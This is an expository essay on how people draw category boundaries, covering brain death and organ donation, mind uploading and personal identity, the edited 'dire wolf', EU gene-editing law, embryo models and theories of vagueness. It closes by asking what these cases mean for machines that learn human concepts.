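Many patients who meet the clinical tests for brain death still release vasopressin, a hormone that helps keep the body's internal conditions stable, in a regulated way. The hypothalamus, a small brain region that the tests don't examine, controls this release. Under a literal reading of the Act, these patients are alive. Some defenders of current practice call the hormone release an "activity" rather than a function, and Bernat argues that "all functions" means all critical ones. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* describes a proposal by Lewis and colleagues to change the Act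 so that doctors could declare death despite such activity. The change would remove the mismatch, but adopting it would also mean conceding that the present wording doesn't fit the practice.

A loss of function is irreversible if nothing could restore it, and permanent if it will not return by itself and nobody will restore it. The distinction matters most for people who donate organs after their hearts stop, who made up 25% of deceased donors worldwide in 2023, according to *Liver transplantation*. Doctors withdraw life support by agreement, the heart stops, and surgeons usually wait five minutes before they operate. Doctors could often restart the heart during those minutes, but they have agreed not to, so the loss of circulation is permanent but not clearly irreversible.

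### Restoring circulation after death

A newer technique, *normothermic regional perfusion*, makes this harder to ignore. Surgeons wait until a doctor has declared death, then pump warm, oxygenated blood through part of the donor's body, which keeps the organs in better condition. In the version that includes the chest, the heart starts to beat again inside the donor. *Contemporary strategies for donor heart preservation in heart transplantation* explains that surgeons first tie off the arteries that lead to the brain.

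The objection concerns the *dead donor rule*, under which surgeons may remove vital organs only from someone who has already died. Doctors declare the donor dead because circulation has stopped, but surgeons then restart it. *The Evolving Role of Extracorporeal In Situ Perfusion Technology* sets out the critics' argument that restarting circulation cancels the declaration, so removing the organs kills the donor. The American College of Physicians has raised similar objections. Turan (2025), in *Thoracoabdominal normothermic regional perfusion*, answers them and argues that the technique is morally required wherever it is affordable and feasible.

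The usual reply is that death is the permanent loss of brain function, a definition that *cDCDD and Heart Procurement* says now has broad international support. On that definition, restarting the heart doesn't bring the donor back to life as long as no blood reaches the brain. The donor then resembles a brain-dead patient on a ventilator, with a heartbeat and no brain function. But injury has already destroyed the brain-dead patient's brain, whereas the donor's might have recovered some function if the surgeons had let blood reach it.

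The Act doesn't settle the matter. Its first criterion requires circulation to have stopped irreversibly, but here it has restarted. Its second requires the loss of all brain functions, but doctors declared the donor dead because the heart had stopped, and nobody tested brain function. *Heart Transplantation and Donation After Circulatory Death in Children* reports that the UK halted the chest version in 2020 over ethical concerns, while Spain and the United States use it.

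In 2026 a European transplant conference published *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*, which recommends that doctors follow the dead donor rule whatever its legal status. Agreement on the rule can't resolve the dispute over brain death, because many people on both sides already accept the rule but disagree about whether the donor is dead.

### Facts, words and obligations

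Veatch used the term "death behaviors" for what becomes appropriate once someone has died. Doctors stop treatment, relatives bury or cremate the body, property passes to the heirs, and a spouse becomes a widow or widower. Under the dead donor rule, surgeons may then take a donor's vital organs, but a surgeon who removes the heart of a living patient kills that patient.

Some of the disagreement about brain death is about facts. Better tests might have shown whether McMath could respond to commands. Researchers can measure whether a patient's hypothalamus still regulates hormones, or how long after blood flow stops a brain can still recover. But Shewmon and many of his opponents accept the same reports of wounds healing and infections clearing, and disagree about whether these amount to the life of an organism.

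Using two terms, which worked with "gestational mother", does not end this dispute about the word "dead". Doctors already distinguish brain death from circulatory death, but the hospital and the family still have to decide whether to turn off the ventilator. The philosopher Baruch Brody argued that some patients do not fully belong to either the living or the dead. He and Amir Halevy proposed different lines for different purposes, so that organ removal could be permissible at one point in the process of dying and burial only later. Critics reply that it would confuse people to hear that a grandmother is partly dead. Under Brody's proposal, someone would also still have to decide what doctors may do at each stage.

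Veatch thought the question was entirely moral: when does it become appropriate to treat someone as dead? His critics point out that gnats and clover also die, and that we don't need a moral theory to determine when. Whether a patient is dead can also be separated from whether surgeons may take the patient's organs. Some people who think brain-dead patients are biologically alive would still allow this with prior consent, and would give up the dead donor rule, which requires donors to be dead before vital organs are removed. They may therefore agree with a transplant surgeon about what to do, even if the surgeon considers the same patient dead.

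The question of what is owed to the patient therefore seems the hardest part of the dispute to settle with better tests and clearer words. McMath's parents and a philosopher who equates death with the loss of consciousness would also still disagree about what a human being is, and so about what has to end when one dies.

Veatch proposed letting people choose among several reasonable definitions of death, with a default for those who don't. Supporters say this respects minorities whose beliefs the law now overrides. Critics answer that whether a patient counts as dead also determines how other people's actions are classified. If an attacker leaves a victim brain-dead, the charge could be murder or aggravated assault depending on which definition the victim had chosen.

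## What do uploads and modified organisms show about where values attach?

In debates over brain death, some people care whether the patient is alive, while others care about something that living patients usually have, such as the capacity for consciousness. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, the philosopher Derek Parfit separates these two kinds of concern by imagining a community in which every couple has exactly two children, always twins, and a child whose twin dies suffers psychological damage. Parents there believe it matters greatly that each child has a twin. When some couples start having triplets, they needn't worry that these children have no twins, because having at least one sibling is what protects a child.

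The parents valued a feature that had always come with having a twin, though they thought they valued the category itself. People sometimes do value the category itself. Someone who refuses to swap a wedding ring for a perfect copy cares about having that particular ring, and listing everything the two have in common won't change their mind.

Whether people value a category or a feature of its members affects how their values transfer to a machine. If they value the category, the machine has to draw the boundary where they do. The exact boundary matters less if they value the feature, because the machine can look for that instead. Ordinary cases don't show which one people value, because the category and the feature occur together.

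### What an upload is, and how far brain emulation has come

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes three ways to make an *upload*, a running computer copy of a particular brain. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, record its neurons and connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny devices each learn to imitate one neuron and then replace it, until no original neurons are left. Nondestructive uploading would read the same information from a living brain without harming it.

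*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causes at a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there wasn't one.

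Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the most publicised recent work is on fruit flies. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a software replica of 139,255 fly neurons in March 2026. The replica made a simulated body walk and groom itself, but it couldn't form memories. In September 2026 researchers released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, and hobbyists soon connected versions of it to video games.

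Mineault (2026) looked into these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. The map records how many connections run between neurons, but not how strong each connection is, how long signals take to cross it, or the electrical properties of each neuron. Modellers have to guess or fit these values. The programmer behind one popular demonstration, in which a fly brain plays a rhythm game, said that it had overtrained on one song and couldn't play others.

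A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as Eon's replica. Zanichelli and colleagues report that computers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but only with simplified biology. No one has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Arguments about human uploads are therefore still about imaginary cases.

### Would an upload be conscious?

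Chalmers divides the question "Will I survive uploading?" into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious, while functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of.

Chalmers argues for functionalism by imagining that a patient's neurons are gradually replaced with parts that do exactly what the old ones did, so the patient's behaviour never changes. If the finished upload is not conscious, the patient's consciousness must have either vanished at one step or faded over many. Chalmers finds it extremely unlikely that replacing one neuron could end consciousness. If consciousness faded, the patient would at some stage have lost, say, all experience of colour and still sincerely insisted that nothing was different. Chalmers doubts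 that a conscious being could be so wrong about its own experience, so he concludes that consciousness would probably last throughout.

The argument assumes that perfect replacement parts are possible, which Chalmers grants for the sake of discussion. The patient's reports can't settle the matter, because a perfect functional copy would give the same reports whether or not consciousness had faded. Chalmers also predicts that people will stop doubting once their friends and relatives have partial uploads and behave normally. He may well be right that people will accept them as conscious, but those people could be wrong.

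### Would it be the same person?

A conscious upload could still be a different person from the one who was uploaded. Suppose technicians upload Dave without harming him, so that there are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his possessions and friends, while DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave isn't Dave when the original brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could make him Dave. On this argument, destructive uploading kills Dave and leaves a copy.

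One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. On this view, Dave is BioDave if BioDave exists and DigiDave otherwise, so whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happened to a different body. Chalmers prefers the reply that Dave splits and survives as both, without being strictly identical to either.

Gradual replacement, however, suggests that a person could survive the loss of their original brain. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills him, but after 100 months nothing of the original brain is left. If Dave dies little by little, the ordinary turnover of matter in everyone's brain might be slowly killing them too. And if he survives a replacement that takes years, it is unclear why he wouldn't survive one that takes hours or seconds, or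 happens all at once.

Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards thinking they would survive instant uploading, but says he would hesitate before trying it.

Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, thinks uploading can't move a person into a computer. He imagines that two societies each have a scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants only a replica to question, because it thinks the real Wittgenstein has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein himself. Both would have to do the same thing with the scan, so if uploading works, there is no difference between bringing someone back and making a copy.

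Olson traces this puzzle to a simpler problem. He argues that people appear to be material things, and probably organisms. A material thing can change all its matter over time, but not all at once, so a dog can't be sent by telegraph. Scanning a person likewise leaves the organism where it was. Some advocates of uploading reply that a person is a pattern, which could move from a brain to a computer as a novel moves from one printed copy to another. Olson answers that patterns don't change, whereas people do, as when they fall asleep and wake up.

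In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Clas Weber defends a view close to one that Olson doubts anyone holds, that gradual uploading could work even if instant uploading couldn't. A car's owner gets the same car back if a mechanic replaces its worn parts during a service, but a different car if the mechanic throws away every part and builds the same model from new ones. Weber explains the difference by *immanent causation*, in which an object's earlier states cause its own later ones. Gradual replacement preserves a lot of this causation, while scanning and copying preserve little or none.

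### Parfit's argument that identity is not what matters

Weber's distinction may explain when people call something the same car or the same brain. Parfit asks why anyone facing surgery should care about that distinction. He imagines that all his brain cells have a defect that will eventually kill him, and that surgeons can replace them with healthy replicas. They could replace a hundredth of his brain in each of a hundred operations. Or they could take out all the old parts before putting in any new ones. Either way, the same new cells end up in the same places. If survival requires the same brain to continue, Parfit lives through the first procedure and dies in the second. He can't believe the order of removing and inserting matters that much.

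Parfit turns this into a general argument:

1. Being the same person over time just consists in other facts, such as the continuity of a body, a brain, memories and intentions.
2. If one fact just consists in others, only those other facts can matter in themselves.
3. So identity can't be what matters. Only the facts that make it up can.

The philosopher Mark Johnston rejects the second step. He thinks the smaller facts can matter because of the larger fact they make up. Parfit replies with the example of a patient who is permanently unconscious but whose heart still beats. He argues that if the heartbeat has no value in itself, it can't gain value by making "alive" the correct word for the patient, and that to think otherwise is to treat language as more important than reality.

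Johnston also objects that if everything consists in facts about particles, and those facts don't matter in themselves, Parfit's argument implies that nothing matters. Parfit answers that he has in mind a closer relation than the one between everything and facts about particles. Someone who understood the word "person" and knew all about a person's bodily and mental continuity could work out whether the person had survived, while someone who knew only how the particles moved could not.

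Another of Parfit's cases doesn't depend on the second step. In it, surgeons can transplant either half of his brain into a new body, and each half can support his whole mental life. If they transplant one half and destroy the other, he survives. If they transplant both, two people wake up, and he can't be identical to both. But his relation to each is the same as if the other had never existed. Parfit concludes that he loses nothing important by having two successors instead of one.

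If Parfit is right, Dave can stop asking whether DigiDave would really be him. It still matters whether DigiDave is conscious, because Parfit insists that whether a creature is in pain is never a question about words. It's also unclear whether Parfit thinks mental continuity is enough without the original brain. In his summary, what matters is that someone alive will be psychologically continuous with him "and/or" have enough of his brain.

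The argument may also weaken the reason for uploading. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that the usual case for wanting a future with uploading assumes that personal survival matters, which makes sense only if identity is more than physical and mental patterns. But the usual case for thinking that uploading would work assumes that identity is only those patterns.

If BioDave and DigiDave both claimed Dave's house, a court would still need an answer and couldn't reply that identity doesn't matter. Parfit accepts that lawmakers might need a rule, for example that a person continues to exist as long as less than half of the body is replaced. He thinks they would be choosing such a rule rather than discovering it.

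### What philosophers and other people believe

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 1,000 philosophers answered a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Of these, 54.2% considered it death, 27.5% considered it survival, and 18.4% gave another answer. Respondents were more evenly divided about a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds a copy from new matter, which 40.1% considered death and 35.2% considered survival. Only the teletransporter produces a living brain, so doubts about digital consciousness may explain some of the difference. More people answered the teletransporter question, so the two groups aren't exactly the same.

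Philosophers' theories of identity predict these verdicts well but imperfectly. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey, 67% of those who favoured a psychological view of identity thought people survive teletransportation, compared with 12% of those who favoured a biological view, but 22% of the psychological group called it death.

The duplication argument assumes that one person cannot exist in two places at once. Many philosophers accept this, but people without philosophical training may not. In experiments that Sara Weaver and John Turri published in 2018, participants consistently judged that one person could be in two places at once. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found in 2014 that people thought a change in moral character altered who someone was more than memory loss did. But as Parfit points out, "not the same person" can mean a changed person or a different one, and the participants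 may have meant a changed person. If so, they were describing which features they valued in a person rather than the conditions for survival.

### Animals that change their appearance

Psychologists have tested similar judgments about animals. In experiments that Frank Keil published in 1989, children heard about doctors who dyed a raccoon black, gave it a white stripe and put a sac of smelly liquid inside it, so that it looked and smelled like a skunk. The youngest children tended to say it was now a skunk, while older children said it was still a raccoon. When Keil described a coffeepot remade into a bird feeder, children of all ages accepted that it was now a bird feeder.

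Older children seem to think that surgery can't change what kind of animal something is, but can change what kind of tool it is. This is likely because they think an animal's kind depends on its birth and its insides, while a tool's kind depends on its use.

Lance Rips reported a related result the same year. Adults read about a birdlike creature that developed an outer shell, transparent wings and extra legs after contact with chemical waste. They judged that it now resembled an insect more than a bird, but was still more likely to be a bird. Other participants read about a creature that changed similarly as it grew up, and they were more willing to judge its kind by its adult form.

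These results suggest that people can judge an animal to resemble one kind while belonging to another, and that the cause of a change affects one judgment more than the other. But when James Hampton and two colleagues revisited Rips's method in 2007, many participants classified the creature by its new appearance and behaviour. Neither Keil nor Rips asked what people would owe the altered animal, so their experiments show how people classify animals but not whether they value those classifications.

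### The dire wolf

In April 2025 Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had read DNA from a tooth and a skull. They made 20 edits to 14 genes in grey wolf cells, cloned the cells and implanted the embryos in dogs, which gave birth to three pups. Fifteen of the edits copied dire wolf variants, and the other five used variants known from living canids, including some that produce a pale coat.

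The company's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, defended the name with a morphological definition of species, under which an animal that looks like a dire wolf is a dire wolf. Palaeontologists also rely on morphology, identifying most extinct species by the shape of their bones because they have little other evidence.

Many specialists rejected the claim. Colossal itself estimates that dire wolves and grey wolves share about 99.5% of their DNA. In a genome of roughly 2.4 billion letters, the remaining 0.5% is about 12 million differences, and the company had copied 15. A 2021 genetic study had also concluded that the two lineages separated more than five million years ago, so the pups' ancestors were grey wolves, however the pups looked. Even the resemblance is uncertain, because nobody has seen a living dire wolf and the pups have no dire wolf parents to teach them how to behave. Shapiro herself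 later described them as cloned grey wolves with 20 edits.

The canid specialists of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) went further and said that the pups were neither dire wolves nor *proxies*, the IUCN's term for animals that could stand in for an extinct species, for example by filling its role in an ecosystem. The second objection matters more for conservation. An ecologist who wants a large predator back on the prairie could accept a good substitute without calling it a dire wolf, but three animals in a fenced reserve are not such a substitute.

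The name mattered in politics anyway. US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum welcomed the announcement, said that "de-extinction" could become a foundation of conservation, and complained that species rarely leave the endangered list. Conservationists feared that officials would protect habitats less if they thought companies could restore lost species. In October 2025, the IUCN's members adopted a policy on synthetic biology in conservation and narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species.

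### Gene-edited plants in European law

A 2001 European Union directive defines a genetically modified organism as one whose genetic material has changed in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. It exempts plants produced by an older method that uses radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this exemption doesn't cover newer techniques such as gene editing. A plant with one deliberate change then faced the full rules for modified organisms, even though a plant with many random changes was exempt.

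The European Commission proposed a different test in 2023. A plant would count as equivalent to a conventional plant if it had no more than 20 changes, all of types that could arise naturally or through conventional breeding. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a version of this test. That version would exempt such plants from most of the rules and require labels on their seeds but not on food. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides would stay under the stricter rules.

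Under the new test, a plant is classified by the kind of change in its DNA rather than by whether the word "modified" applies to it. That should satisfy people whose main worry is that engineers might introduce changes that breeding could not. Others still object, and the agreement keeps edited plants out of organic farming. If two plants had identical DNA, one through a chance mutation and the other through editing, only the first could be organic. People who want that rule care about how the plant came about, which no test of the plant itself would reveal.

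### Embryo models

Many countries forbid scientists to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point the embryo can no longer split into twins, and the *primitive streak* appears. This is a band of cells that marks the start of the body's main axis. Scientists can now grow *embryo models*, clusters of stem cells that organise themselves much as an early embryo does. In 2023 a team at Israel's Weizmann Institute reported models that resembled a 14-day human embryo. The team used no egg or sperm, so the 14-day limit could not be counted from fertilisation.

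Australian law defines a human embryo partly by its potential to develop as far as the primitive streak, and in 2021 the regulator decided that one type of embryo model met the definition. The International Society for Stem Cell Research's 2025 guidelines set rules for embryo models without requiring anyone to decide whether they are embryos. Researchers must have a scientific reason for making a model, fix an end point in advance and accept oversight. They must not transfer a model to a human or animal womb, or grow one outside the body to the point where it might be viable.

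These rules work well for people who object to embryo research because an embryo could become a baby, since they can ask whether a model could too. The evidence so far suggests that current models can't. When researchers in China transferred monkey embryo models to female monkeys, some of the animals showed early signs of pregnancy, but no foetus developed. The ban on transfer prevents anyone from running the same test with human models, so their potential is hard to measure. People who think that every human embryo deserves protection, whatever its prospects, still need to know whether a model is an embryo.

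### When naming the feature helps

| Case | A person who values a feature may ask | A person who values the category may ask |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Is it conscious, and does it continue my memories and plans? | Is it me? |
| Edited wolf | Can it do what dire wolves did in the wild? | Does it descend from dire wolves? |
| Edited plant | Could breeding have produced the same change? | Did someone engineer it? |
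| Embryo model | Could it develop into a baby? | Is it a human embryo? |

Naming the feature people care about helps most with the plants and the wolves. Regulators can examine a plant's DNA and ecologists can watch what a predator does, so people who care only about those things can agree even if they disagree about the word. It helps less with uploads, because detecting consciousness is at least as hard as defining identity. The feature can also have boundary cases of its own, such as an embryo model that might develop for a few weeks and then stop.

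In three of the four cases, people who value the category care about history: which brain came before, which animals were the ancestors, or how the plant got its mutation. A machine can't learn this history by examining only the thing in front of it. If a machine told to preserve an endangered wolf categorises wolves by appearance and behaviour, it might let the last wild pack die and replace it with edited dogs that hunt the same prey. That might satisfy people who want the deer kept in check, but not those who want the wolf lineage to continue, because it would be extinct.

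## Is there a right answer at the boundary for a machine to learn?

A machine can match the human category of wolves, or of living patients, only if people have a single category. But people disagree with one another about unusual cases, and the same person often gives a different answer a few weeks later.

### How far people agree

The standard measurement comes from *Natural categories*, in which McCloskey and Glucksberg gave 30 Princeton students 540 pairs of words, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the first belonged to the second. The students answered the same questions again about a month later. A separate group of 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category.

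*Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) reports that students, on average, gave the minority answer to 17% of the questions and changed their own answer on 12%. A replication in 2006 found 19% and 10%, respectively. Both kinds of disagreement were concentrated on items of middling typicality. For instance, students disagreed with one another about bookends, and individual students changed their own answers about them.

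These figures limit how well any machine could match the students. A machine that always gave the majority's answer would have matched a given student 83% of the time. Two students would have matched each other on between about 71% and 82% of the questions, depending on how evenly the disagreement was spread across items. Students repeated their own earlier answers 88% of the time, so a machine that perfectly reproduced one student's first session would have disagreed with that student on about 12% of the questions a month later.

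Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of the items and found that 324 of them, or two-thirds, got a "yes" from between 5% and 95% of the students. Everyday conversation surely produces less disagreement, because people talk about typical items such as chairs more often than borderline ones such as bookends.

People can disagree about category membership in two ways. One person may think a sport must be competitive while another thinks it must take physical effort, so they disagree about chess. Philosophers call this *criterial vagueness*. Two people who both require effort may still disagree about whether hiking takes enough effort, which is *degree vagueness*.

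Verheyen and colleagues had 60 Belgian students classify 132 items twice, a month apart. Only eight items, including goldfish, tennis and hammers, got the same answer both times from every student. The researchers used a statistical model to infer which criterion each set of answers followed, and found that 73% of the students had switched criteria between sessions in at least one of the six categories. Before this study, psychologists had mostly assumed that people who change an answer keep the same criterion and move only the threshold. The researchers had chosen categories where earlier work had found two competing criteria, so switching is probably less common elsewhere.

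If the Belgian results carry over to words like "alive", the same doctor might judge by brain activity one day and by pulse another.

### How many concepts can share a word

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count the different concepts that people attach to the same noun. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each person the name of an animal or an American politician. Someone given "finch" saw 36 pairs of other animals, such as a whale and a penguin, and chose the one in each pair that was more similar to a finch. Each pair came up twice, and people repeated their choice 88% of the time.

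The researchers then sorted people into groups with similar answers. Their method favoured fewer groups and added another only when doing so explained the answers better, after allowing for people's inconsistency. It found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician.

A sample of about 90 people per word will miss rare groups, so Marti and colleagues borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have failed to catch. In its simple form,

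estimated total = S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2f₂),

where S is the number of groups found, n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ is the number with two. Suppose 90 people fall into eight groups, three of which have a single member and one of which has two. The formula adds about 4.5, for a total of roughly 12. Using a refined version, the researchers concluded that even common nouns have at least 10 to 30 measurably different variants in the population.

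In a second experiment, 1,000 new participants answered questions about features instead, and the numbers were similar. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided over whether seals are graceful.

The study didn't ask participants what counts as a finch, so its results don't show that people have 10 to 30 different *categories* of finch. Two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and both be certain that it is a bird. Some of the variation may also reflect what people know about finches rather than what they mean by the word.

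The study gives better evidence that people misjudge how many others agree with them. On every trial, participants guessed how many people out of 100 would choose as they had. They guessed about two-thirds whether the true figure was close to zero or as high as 80, and guessed higher only for choices that nearly everyone shared. A developer who writes "person" in a machine's instructions may likewise overestimate how many others share their understanding of the word.

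### A hidden boundary

There can be a right answer even when people disagree, as there is when they disagree about the population of a city. Philosophers explain disagreement about boundary cases in several ways, which have different consequences for a machine. The patient on the ventilator can illustrate all of them. Suppose that this patient's brain cells die one after another over several hours. Someone who thinks death is the loss of brain function has to decide how much loss is enough, while someone who goes by the heartbeat will say that the patient is still alive. "Alive" is therefore vague here both in degree and in criterion.

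*Epistemicism* is the view that vagueness is a form of ignorance. Timothy Williamson, its best-known defender, holds that heaps have an exact lower limit. As someone takes sand away, the removal of one particular grain turns a heap into something that isn't a heap, though we can never find out which grain. In an essay for general readers, Williamson (2016) asks a similar question about when, during brain death, there is no longer a person. An epistemicist would say that "alive" stops applying to the patient when one particular cell dies, and that nobody will ever find out which cell.

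Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, says that epistemicists have to make it credible that such sharp cut-offs exist and explain why we can't locate them. Their usual explanation of why we can't locate them is fairly good. A word's boundary depends on how everybody uses it, in ways too complicated to trace. If people had used "alive" slightly differently, the boundary would have been somewhere else and nobody would have noticed, so anyone who named the right cell would just have been lucky.

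It is harder to explain what would set the exact boundary of a vague word. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, observes that neither our concept of baldness nor our linguistic practices specify an exact number of hairs, and it is hard to see what else could. Epistemicists, who hold that such boundaries exist, mostly argue that the alternatives are worse. Williamson wants to keep standard logic, in which every statement is either true or false, and a word with no sharp boundary seems to produce statements that are neither.

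If epistemicism is right, the category has a sharp boundary and the machine's verdicts can be right or wrong, but human verdicts near the boundary are poor evidence of where it lies. Even the majority could be mistaken. More labelled examples would shrink the uncertain region but not eliminate it, and no test could confirm the machine's final answer. It would be sensible to treat the verdict as a gamble on an unknown fact, in which one possible outcome is killing a living patient.

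### Several permitted sharpenings

According to *supervaluationism*, a vague word can be made precise in several ways that all respect its clear uses, and nothing in the language picks out one of them, so there is no hidden cut-off. A statement containing the word is true if it is true on all of these precise versions, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

As an example, the permitted sharpenings of "alive" could be the four one-feature rules from the earlier counting exercise. A healthy person passes all four and a stone passes none. The patient on the ventilator passes two and fails two, so "this patient is alive" is neither true nor false. "This patient is either alive or not alive" is still true, because each rule classifies the patient as one or the other.

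To match the human category, a machine would then have to reproduce the gap. If it applied the brain rule to every patient, it would be making the sort of choice that Hart thought someone has to take responsibility for, rather than a mistake about the word.

It is hard to say where the gap begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of twilight, which lies between day and night but has no clear starting point, so "borderline" seems to have borderline cases too.

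Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012), in *The Rumsfeld Effect*, found evidence of this problem in people's answers. In their first experiment, 32 students judged 150 statements twice, a week apart. Some statements were about categories ("An olive is a fruit") and others were general knowledge. Half the students could answer only "true" or "false", while the others could also say they weren't 100% sure. On general knowledge, the extra option raised consistency from 82% to 90%, presumably because people who don't know a fact one week still don't know it the next. On categories it made no difference (82% and 81%). Across three experiments, 4% to 7% of category judgments switched between definitely true and definitely false from one test to the next, compared with 1% to 3% for general knowledge.

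Hampton and colleagues think this makes trouble for both accounts. Supervaluationists need the edges of the unclear region to be firmer than the original boundary, and in these data they weren't. Epistemicists have to explain why people who can tell when they don't know a fact show no such awareness about categories. An epistemicist could answer that the theory is about where the boundary is and doesn't predict that people will notice their ignorance of it. That seems fair. But whichever account is right, on this evidence developers wouldn't get cleaner labels for the remaining items by letting human labellers answer "unclear", because the labellers would be just as inconsistent about what is clearly a fruit as about what is a fruit.

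### A negotiation over the word

David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue that many disputes of this kind are about how people *ought* to use a word. In one of their examples, two sports commentators disagree about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Both know all about the horse, and each may be using "athlete" consistently in his own way. They disagree because calling someone an athlete confers honour, and they differ over whether a horse should get it. Plunkett and Sundell call this *metalinguistic negotiation*. Such arguments can be well worth having, because applying a word can have practical consequences. Treaties forbid an interrogation method if it counts as "torture", and surgeons may take a patient's heart if the patient counts as "dead".

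On this account, a doctor who says the ventilator patient is dead and a mother who says her child is alive are each proposing a way to use the word "dead", for reasons that concern what may happen next. The mother would surely reply that she is talking about her child, not about a word. Plunkett and Sundell can answer that people often negotiate over words without realising it. This is plausible for the racehorse but hard to test for the patient, because two people who held different beliefs about what death is would say the same things as two people negotiating over the word.

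If they are right, past usage contains no settled answer for a machine to learn. It contains the positions people have taken and perhaps shows which side is ahead. A machine that answers anyway takes part in the negotiation. If it is widely used, it could also influence how people talk, and later models would then learn from usage it had helped create.

### A category redesigned for a purpose

*Conceptual engineering* changes a category so that it serves its purpose better. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted new criteria for planets. Pluto stopped being one because it has not cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, as the new criteria require, not because anyone had discovered that it never met the old standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we judge a proposal to sharpen a word by its simplicity, its fruitfulness and how much existing usage it preserves,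 and the best balance sometimes excludes things that used to be clear members. Brody and Halevy's proposal to draw one line for organ removal and another for burial is also conceptual engineering.

A machine would then need a specification from whoever designed the category, and the old human category would be only a starting point. This looks like the most convenient of the four accounts for an engineer, but a new definition can replace the original question with a different one. One example in the encyclopedia is whether you have decapitated a two-headed man if you cut off one of his heads. Stipulating that "decapitate" means "remove a head" gives an answer, but to a different question that sounds the same. Similarly, a hospital could make its machine obey "do not bury the living" by narrowing "living" until the rule caused no inconvenience. A redesigned category can preserve a value only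 if the people who hold that value accept the new category as a way of stating it.

### When the facts are not all in

Some of these accounts are compatible. Someone could believe that "alive" has a hidden boundary and still want hospitals to use a designed one. But on all four accounts, a machine can't find the correct verdict on the ventilator patient by collecting more human judgments, because that verdict is unknowable, doesn't exist, is still being negotiated, or has yet to be designed. Matching the human category exactly is therefore not a well-defined target at the boundary, though it is a reasonable one for healthy people and stones.

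Some boundary cases that seem to have no right answer do have one. A snake's tail, for example, begins where its rib cage ends. The philosopher Israel Scheffler drew the lesson that one should never stop inquiring just because a question looks indeterminate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates *relative* borderline cases, which some further test could settle, from *absolute* ones, which no inquiry could. Whether McMath could respond to commands was a relative case. If "alive" names a natural kind, as Putnam and Kripke thought "gold" does, further inquiry may settle more of the dispute over brain death than now seems possible.

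Hampton recounts that the psychologist Charles Kalish asked people whether category membership was a matter of fact, like whether a number is prime, or a matter of opinion, like whether Florida is a good place for a holiday. Kalish found no clear evidence that people regarded either biological or man-made categories as governed by rules.

### Extending a concept in the human way

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that the way a machine extends a concept can matter a great deal, even if no fact settles how to extend it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, but the essay gives only his own views.

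He starts from how philosophers analyze a concept like knowledge or right action. They propose a general account, test it on unusual cases, and revise either the account or their verdicts until the two are consistent. People do something similar, less formally, whenever they apply a concept to unfamiliar cases. Advanced AI systems will have to do a lot of this, because they will face situations that no human has faced and will themselves change the world in which people's concepts developed.

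Carlsmith thinks it plausible that in many such cases there is no objectively correct way to extend the concept, and that people still care how it is extended. They may be unable to describe their own way of extending it, which is probably complicated and partly an accident of human psychology. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People who start with the same values could reach different verdicts if they refined those values differently. Someone can still be attached to one method of refining them because it is their own.

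Language offers a milder case. No fact outside English makes "selfies" the right plural of "selfie", but a learner who said "selfien" would be wrong. Speakers extended an old pattern to a new word, and a learner has to extend it the same way. Carlsmith accordingly asks for "human-like" philosophy rather than "correct" philosophy. Teaching it might be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching mathematics, where we might expect any rational being to arrive at similar methods.

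He expects very capable systems to know how people would extend their concepts, since they will be better than people at predicting almost anything. He worries that they may not be disposed to extend those concepts the same way. Training for this disposition could be unusually hard, because nobody finds out whether an ethical judgment was right the way a forecaster eventually finds out whether a forecast came true. Researchers can see what opinion people settle on, but that opinion could still be wrong.

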